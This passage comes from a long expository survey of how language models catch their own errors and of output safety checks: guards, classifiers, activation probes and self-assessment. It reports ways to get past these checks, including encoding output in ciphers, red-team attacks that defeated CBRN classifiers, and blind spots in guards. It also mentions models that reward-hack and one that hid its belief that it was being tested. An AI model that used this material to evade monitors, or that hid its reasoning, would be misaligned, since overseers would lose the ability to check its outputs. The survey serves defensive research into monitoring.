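For example, if a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors when they appear in the user's message, but from only 28 when the same 100 appear in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. A model that recovers equally often in both cases has a blind spot of zero.

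Tsui used 286 very easy questions, 1,313 word problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a reasoning error, and 448 mathematical solutions containing errors that language models had actually made. Across 14 openly available models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It also appeared in the two Claude models Tsui reports, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On problems about logic and keeping track of objects, the average was 62.8%.

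Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The next table shows how often models recovered from errors in their own replies, as a percentage averaged over the three sets of problems. The last column is for a version of the same model, or a close relative, that reasons before answering:

| Model | Without "Wait" | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
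|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57 | 90 | 91 |
| phi-4 | 33 | 70 | 71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12 | 87 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 79 | 89 |

Adding the word "Wait" can't teach a model mathematics, so these models must already have been able to find the errors. But the accuracy figures come only from replies that contain an error, so they don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Anyone who wanted to add it routinely would need to know that.

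Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median number of words such as "Wait" and "However" per example is zero in the usual collections of example conversations, but 170 in one collection made with reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from such a collection cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mathematical and hardly any of the examples were. The model apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models mostly had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

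There is also some evidence from inside the models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui recorded the activation h at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two versions:

d = (1/N) Σ (h in its own reply − h in the user's message)

Subtracting a multiple of the direction d from the model's activations while it processed an error in its own reply made it correct more errors. A direction calculated from the word problems also worked on the other sets, while a random direction generally had little effect. But adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along d, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

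### What the blind spot measures

The two versions differ in more than authorship, so Tsui makes a narrower claim than that d represents "I wrote this". When the error is in the user's message, the model must begin a reply, but when the error is in its own reply, the model is mid-turn, and the most natural thing to do after "The answer is 3." is stop. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from models' tendency to stop there rather than from an inability to recognise the error. The success of "Wait" fits this explanation, since replies don't normally end with that word.

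Tsui inserted most of the errors, which was necessary for an exact comparison, so 64.5% is not the rate at which models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, or they may have failed to react to them both in their own text and in the user's. So the blind spot exists for natural errors too, but these results give no reason to expect that "Wait" would fix most of them.

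### A mathematical explanation

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a theory of why the blind spot occurs. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's activations that later steps may weaken or strengthen. If hₜ is the activation at step t, then Jₜ is the Jacobian that records how small changes in hₜ₋₁ affect hₜ. Multiplying these tables together gives the effect of an early disturbance after T steps:

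F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is roughly the largest factor by which F stretches a disturbance without changing its direction. A disturbance multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about an eighth of its size after 20 steps, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows nearly sevenfold. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the disturbance then persists and makes the model as confident in the wrong continuation as in the right one. In their account, the blind spot does not affect errors in the user's message because these enter as fixed text.

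The theory makes four assumptions:

- No single step can stretch a disturbance beyond some fixed limit.
- The activation at each step is the previous step's activation plus an adjustment.
- The largest stretching factor belongs to only one direction.
- Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) changes the model by a limited amount at a time. Only the part of the theory about training needs this.

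The assumption about adding to the previous activation is the most doubtful. In a transformer, the additions run from layer to layer, not from one token to the next, and attention can reach any earlier token. A disturbance could fade from nearby activations while the wrong answer remained in the text, where the model could still read it. The account of the user's message doesn't fit Tsui's experiment either, because Tsui inserted the error as text in both versions.

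The explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. The theory holds that a word triggers correction if its effect on the activations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu put the effect of "Wait" at 0.243, well above the threshold of 0.026 for ρ = 0.95. But their own theorem implies that a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. Llama-3-8B does have a blind spot, and they estimate its ρ at 1.31. The threshold is negative at that value, so any word would be enough to remove the blind spot.

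Their measurements fit both their explanation and Tsui's. Two models with ρ above 1 had blind spots of 64% and 62%, and two with ρ below 1 had 10% and 7%. But the second pair had also had reinforcement learning, so Tsui's explanation predicts the same difference. The main results also give a starting average of 64.5% for these four models, although their separate figures average about 36%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's figure for a different set of models. Until someone resolves these inconsistencies, the training data is the better-supported explanation.

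### Did the model mean to say that?

A model could also judge its text by comparing it with what it had been about to write. Lindsey tested this in 2025 on several Claude models. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then put a random word, such as "bread", in the model's reply. In the next turn, the model had to say whether it had meant the word or said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

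The models could have worked out in two ways that they hadn't intended to say "bread". A model might reread the sentence and see that "bread" is an odd response to it. Or it might check its activations from before the reply, which contain some record of what it was going to say. To find out which, Lindsey added a pattern for "bread" to the activations on the sentence that preceded the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it.

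Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect. The right pattern also failed when Lindsey added it after the inserted word, at the question about whether the model had meant it. The effect therefore depended on both the content of the earlier activations and their position before the reply. It was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and required choosing the right layer, slightly over halfway through the model. One possible mechanism is an attention head that compares the word in the reply with the earlier prediction.

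The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Adding a pattern for "bread" on top of the sentence may have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that the word looked like a reasonable response when the model reread it. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence accurately, but that shows only that the wording survived. The model could also have done something between rereading the raw text and recalling an intention.

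*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up on Llama 3.1 70B, comes closer to recall. It used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The model answered, then reported whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. While a model reads, it stores information about each token for attention heads to look up later. The researchers replaced the information stored for the user's message with what the model would have stored for the other prompt.

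This changed the model's verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food but the stored information came from the haggis prompt, it wrongly reported that its answer wasn't its own. The researchers could produce this false alarm in all eight topics they tried, though the timing of the replacement mattered in some. When they had inserted a beginning about haggis, the same replacement stopped the model from reporting it. In the five topics where they tested this, the probability of reporting an insertion fell from between 56% and 99% to below 1% in four topics and 16% in the other.

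The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the whole answer, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report on it. Similarly, a line's length entered the J-space only when a question called for it.

Newer models don't reliably notice insertions in ordinary use. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as a liking for small independent games over expensive ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful instructions, it caught 95% of insertions in its reasoning. But models that only had to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that something was wrong.

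Some of this recognition relies on clues that have little to do with intention. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style made Anthropic's models more likely to deny having written a text. Some other models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded, which would make them unreliable at identifying their own mistakes.

### An intended mistake

Checking whether a model intended to write a word doesn't show whether the word is correct. When GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", it had probably predicted "changed", so consulting its earlier activations would only have confirmed that the word was intended. This kind of check can catch words that someone else inserted, and perhaps an unlikely token picked during sampling, but it would miss an error in the prediction itself.

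The initials puzzle might give the opposite result. A model that spelled CATS from separate votes for its letters would not have intended beforehand to write about cats. A researcher could ask the model whether it meant to write the word, then repeat the test after adding a pattern for "cats" to the earlier activations. If the model denied intending a correct answer until the pattern was added, that would be new evidence that it had spelled the word without representing it. So far, though, the introspection results cover single words and topics in ordinary conversation, and Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

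### Judging translations

Most of the tests above use ordinary text, but several studies have had models judge their own translations. They usually find that the models are too generous. In *FiRE* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B compared translations into Chinese, some of which came from slightly earlier versions of the same models. Both preferred translations from their own model family more often than human judges did.

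According to *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), the problem is worse in languages with little training text, where each model relies on a narrow set of phrases that makes its own translations easier for it to recognise. This is worrying because people most need help with checking in these languages.

*MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a study of translation from classical languages, compared two model judges. In all 12 conditions, the judge inside the translation system scored the output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than the judge used to report the results. A judge that scored every translation leniently would produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence of favouritism. The judge also had to list the errors in each translation in plain language and base its score on them, but in 96% of cases the score didn't match its own list.

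Familiarity may explain much of the favouritism. G. and Lindsey found that five models continued their own text with more confidence than text by other models, and a judge may mistake predictability for quality. But a predictable translation can still be wrong. To find that *ferme* ("farm") is a mistranslation of "firm", the judge has to check the source, because a French sentence about a farm famous for its sausages sounds fine.

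### Judging decoded messages

This difficulty is greater with ciphers. A model that has decoded a message can easily tell whether the result mentions an animal. To tell whether the result is correct, it has to check the ciphertext, which it may have no reason to do if the English is fluent. If it wrote "others" for "otters", it will see only a sensible sentence about collaborating with others when it rereads the result. The errors GPT-4 made by guessing are the hardest to catch by reading because they make the message sound more normal.

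A model may answer wrongly even when its own reply contains correct working. In Prabhakar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer just after writing out every letter correctly.

Encoding the message again is a better check than rereading it. If the result differs from the original ciphertext by even one letter, as it would for "changed", there is a mistake. But a model with the ciphertext still in its context might copy it instead of encoding the message, and so miss its own mistake. It would be safer to give the model only the decoded message, in a new conversation, and use an ordinary program to compare its output with the original ciphertext.

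*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) uses a round trip of this sort for something simpler than a cipher. Each of 19 models turned numbers from 0 to 100 into expressions of probability and then turned the expressions back into numbers. A test with ciphers could borrow two features of this design. The first is that it allows for the information lost in the code, since a model that uses only a few expressions can't recover every number. The second is that it shuffles the pairs of starting and recovered numbers to check that the model's results are better than its general habits would produce. With ciphers, shuffling would expose a model that returned likely sentences whatever it had encoded.

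A researcher could look for a blind spot by combining this material with Tsui's method. The researcher would give the model the same ciphertext and the same wrong decoding, with "others" for "otters", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Some of the wrong decodings should be unlikely sentences, so that the errors can be detected from the English alone. If the model corrected the user's errors but not its own, the blind spot would extend to decoding. If it caught only the unlikely sentences, wherever they appeared, it would be judging the English rather than checking it against the ciphertext.

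## Can a check on the output be relied on?

An output check inspects what a model has written, or is writing, before someone accepts the text. Re-encoding a decoded message is an unusually reliable check because an ordinary program can compare the result with the ciphertext. Most checks require judging what a text means. Companies use such checks to stop replies that contain dangerous instructions or private information, and a translation service could use one to look for mistakes.

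### What each check reads

Checks of this kind differ in what they read, when they read it and what they need in order to work:

| Check | What it reads | When | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model notices a problem as it writes | Its own activations and the text so far | During writing | The model represents the problem in time, and this changes what it writes next |
| The same model rereads the text in a fresh conversation | The text, with the source if someone supplies it | Afterwards | The model can read the text and doesn't repeat the mistake that produced it |
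| A separate model reads the text | The text, often with the request | During or after writing | It can read the text, and its verdict depends on the text |
| A probe reads the activations | The writing model's internal state | Before or during writing | The activations contain the relevant content in a form the probe can detect |

In the initials puzzle, Lindsey and colleagues found no representation of the weapon in Haiku until it had written the weapon's name, so until then neither Haiku nor a probe for the word's meaning would have had anything to detect. For a separate model reading the reply, the name would have been an ordinary English word.

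The model that Fang and Marks trained to reason in ROT-13 is the opposite case. Its text was only ciphertext, but its activations contained English words. So checking the text can reveal something that checking the activations does not, and vice versa.

### Plain text and encoded text

When a model decodes a message into plain English, anyone who reads English can judge whether it is acceptable. If the model leaves its reply encoded, the reader has to decode it first. A reader who can't at least knows there is a problem. It is worse if the reader guesses wrong, as GPT-4 did when it turned "otters" into "others", because the reader then approves a message that the text doesn't contain.

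Safety training on ordinary text has not always carried over to encoded text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues proved in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can determine what an output means without information about which transformations the recipient can undo.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes. For any output a filter permits, some reversible code turns a forbidden message into that output. If the recipient might know the code, the output might carry the forbidden message, so a filter that has to catch every such message must block it. The same is true of every other output, so the filter can only block everything or block nothing.

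This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that filters usually fail. Two people can agree in private that "Stay calm" means anything they like, and nobody could discover the meaning from the words alone. But models often apply unfamiliar codes badly, as GPT-4's scores on rare shifts showed, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their assumption may not hold for a model without tools. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

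The theorem also concerns a filter that sees only the output. A check that reads the request as well may find the transformation described there, but this doesn't solve the problem in general. A request can contain a program, and a classic theorem about computation implies that no single method can work out what every program does.

When a user openly requests a cipher, a simpler solution is to have the model write its reply in plain language, run the check on that version, and then encode it with an ordinary program. Because the program follows the cipher's rule exactly, the user receives the same message that was checked.

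A translation needs a check that can read the target language, and some checks do this much better than others. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new processor, compares guards, which are models that classify text as safe or unsafe. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. On replies, Llama Guard 4 scored 68 out of 100 in English and 60 across French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the strongest guard in the comparison, scored 84 in English and 83 across the other five languages. Those five are all widely written, so the results are weak evidence of how well guards work in languages with less training text.

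### A guard that hardly read the reply

A separate model can fail even when the text is in plain English. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a small guard that reads a reply while another model is writing it. For each token t, the guard estimates the probability pₜ that the reply so far is unsafe. It stops the reply at the first token where

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

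The higher threshold lets a single token stop a very short reply. The lower one catches a reply that gradually becomes unsafe, even when no single token stands out.

The first version of the guard averaged an F1 of 72.8 on six benchmarks. The researchers then gave it pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. It judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each reply would give 25%, so the guard must usually have given both replies the same verdict, which means it was mostly judging the request.

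Lenin and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which only 2.2% of the unsafe replies began with any safe text. The guard could therefore do well in training by deciding from the request alone. They wrote 106,043 new examples in which safe and unsafe replies answered the same request, and about half of the unsafe replies began harmlessly. They trained a copy of the guard on these examples and averaged its weights with those of the original. The average F1 rose to 83.6, and false alarms across 12,347 test replies fell from 1,465 to 912.

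A guard can also pass the matched-pair test for the wrong reason. In an earlier attempt, the safe and unsafe replies in each pair came from different models. Accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each reply.

The final guard still missed 30.1% of the unsafe replies in WildGuardTest, one of the six benchmarks. On another, Aegis 2.0, it missed only 7.9% but wrongly flagged 27% of the safe replies. Some of these may not be real errors. When the researchers reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4% at least partly to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18.1% to disagreements about what the rules should forbid. A single miss rate for output classifiers would therefore mean little without the texts and rules used to measure it.

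### Reading the reply with the request

A check shouldn't rely on the request alone, but it may need the request to interpret the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's earlier system, which used separate classifiers for the request and the reply, missed some replies that looked harmless in isolation. Its replacement reads both together.

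Testers then tried to get each system to allow detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a serious failure when a single approach worked on more than five of eight questions. They also measured how much ordinary traffic each system would refuse:

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
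| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers found two serious failures in 226,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the earlier system's rate, a difference that could be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with 19 expected at the earlier rate. That is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and the payments to testers changed between rounds.

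These tests are more demanding than a benchmark because people were trying to find the classifiers' mistakes. But someone can still get through even when the failure rate is low. Expert testers outside the main programme got past the version with two classifiers on every question, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Probes as safeguards

The probe in the last system reads activations that Claude has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe, which used every layer of the model. It did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

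Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, use probes to protect private information. In one scenario, an assistant with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent. It may discuss the patient's policy and current conditions, but not the rest of the medical history. Before the assistant replies, the probe takes the activation a at the last token of the agent's message and calculates

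s = w · a

where w is a direction that the probe has learned from examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests. If s is above a threshold, the assistant refuses.

The researchers also tested requests that told the assistant to shift every letter of its reply. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the probes remained highly accurate at all but the earliest layers, though they separated the two kinds of request slightly less clearly. A filter would have had to decode the shifted reply before checking it, whereas the probes classified the request before there was any reply.

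So the result shows that the extra instruction didn't hide the purpose of the request, but not that a probe can detect what an encoded reply says. This probe also couldn't catch a model that disclosed something private in reply to a harmless request. The first version of HaloGuard had much the same weakness, so using the two together would do little to catch harmful replies to harmless requests.

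The probe's high accuracy may also be partly due to the same prompts having appeared in its training data. For this scenario, Das and Fioretto combined 80 prompts with 200 patient profiles to make 16,000 examples. No combination was in both the training and test sets, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles.

Probes can also be specific to one kind of content or one version of a model. A probe the researchers trained to detect harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy on the privacy requests. Probes for one version of Qwen lost accuracy at most layers when the researchers applied them to a version with further training. A company would probably need different probes for different kinds of content, and would have to retrain them whenever it changed the model.

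To test whether a probe can judge an encoded reply, a researcher could ask a model to encode either a greeting or an apology and let it choose which. The request would be the same every time, so a probe could tell greetings from apologies only by using what the model had chosen to write. Fang and Marks found English words in their ROT-13 model, which makes it plausible that a probe would succeed, at least for a familiar cipher.

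Some probes already track what a model is doing instead of what a user wants. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Probes for this signal can detect reward hacking as it happens.

### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

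During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which no check on the output could have found. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description of an activation needs checking by other methods, as did the reconstructions by Fang and Marks.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic now considers such tools urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their work without writing it out, checks on the text will find less.

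According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate internal activity into text. But his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Combining two checks

If no single check is reliable enough, the obvious solution is to use two. Suppose that each of them misses 10% of the texts it should catch, and that a flag from either one stops a text. A bad text then gets through only if both miss it:

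P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of faulty texts and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on the same texts, together they still miss 10%, so the second check adds nothing.

Two checks can be close to the second case even if neither influences the other. In an invented example, one bad text in ten is in cipher. Each check misses 91% of the texts in cipher and 1% of the others, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, together they miss

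0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.083

or 8.3% of the bad texts. Almost all of these are in cipher, because both checks find the same texts difficult. Someone trying to get a text past the checks would also look for exactly those texts, so the average over ordinary traffic may be too optimistic.

The figure for a model that checks its own text is probably nearer 10% than 1%, because the false beliefs and expectations that caused a mistake can also hide it, and because the blind spot makes the model less likely to correct its own reply.

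Starting a fresh conversation removes the blind spot that comes from the text being in the model's own reply, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge. The new conversation also lacks the source unless someone supplies it. A different model is a better checker, though it may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

Self-checks are still useful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after it replies. It records whether the request may have been harmful, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

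These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count conversations that both missed. High agreement is also easier to achieve when Claude has refused a request, because the refusal shows that it has already recognised a problem. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified, so the system and those methods can't be failing in all the same cases.

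The best evidence for combining different kinds of check comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They compared the scores that a probe and two external classifiers gave to the same exchanges. The two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the better classifier. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

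This is a little surprising, because all three learned from the same kind of data and the probe reads the model it checks. What a check reads may matter as much as which model it belongs to. The researchers compared scores rather than misses, so their result doesn't give a figure for the equation above. They also used the test data to choose the weight for each score, although equal weights worked almost as well.

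### Counting false alarms

A second check can also create new mistakes. Suppose that each check misses 10% of bad texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The effect of combining them depends on whether one flag is enough to stop a text:

| Rule and type of failure | Bad texts missed | Harmless texts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either flag is enough, independent failures | 1% | About 4% |
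| Both must flag the text, independent failures | 19% | 0.04% |
| Either rule, identical failures | 10% | 2% |

Anthropic's newest system combines scores from a probe and a classifier instead of using either of the two simple rules. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's, so a strong score from one can outweigh a mildly opposing score from the other. The classifier can't correct the probe's misses in the remaining 94.5%, because it never receives that traffic. The probe therefore has to send on far more exchanges than the system finally refuses.

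Lenin and colleagues describe three kinds of false alarm. A guard may flag a text because of a word, such as "shoot" in a text about photography. It may flag a legitimate explanation because the topic is close to a forbidden one. It may also flag a safe reply, even a refusal, because the request sounded harmful. Haiku made a similar mistake when it refused a harmless question about detecting a weapon whose name was written with spaces between the letters.

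Reducing a guard's false alarms carelessly can make it miss more unsafe replies. In one experiment, relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones halved the false-alarm rate. But the guard also caught 17 percentage points fewer of the unsafe replies, because it had started to classify whole topics as safe.

The trade-off isn't fixed, however. *Exstill* reports that its larger guard flagged 9.8% of harmless requests that sound harmful, while three public guards flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. One of the three, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, flagged more than twice as many as the new guard despite an almost identical F1 score on harmful content. The test used requests rather than replies, but it shows that guards with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they raise false alarms.

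A guard can both miss attacks and raise false alarms. In the insurance scenario, Das and Fioretto gave Llama Guard 4 the privacy rules and had it judge whole conversations. It missed 65% of the attempts to obtain private information and flagged every harmless conversation.

Encoded text makes the choice harder because a check may be unable to read it. Blocking all unreadable text would also stop film spoilers in ROT-13 and ordinary computer data in Base64, while letting it through would leave it unchecked.

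The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Zhang and colleagues set their system to a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the system catches 78% of those. In a million conversations, it would flag 780 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. That may be acceptable if the flags help people decide what to review, especially since each comes with a priority. If every flag blocked a reply, the system would block replies in nearly 10,000 harmless conversations. By comparison, the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would refuse about 500 conversations in a million, including any that should be refused.
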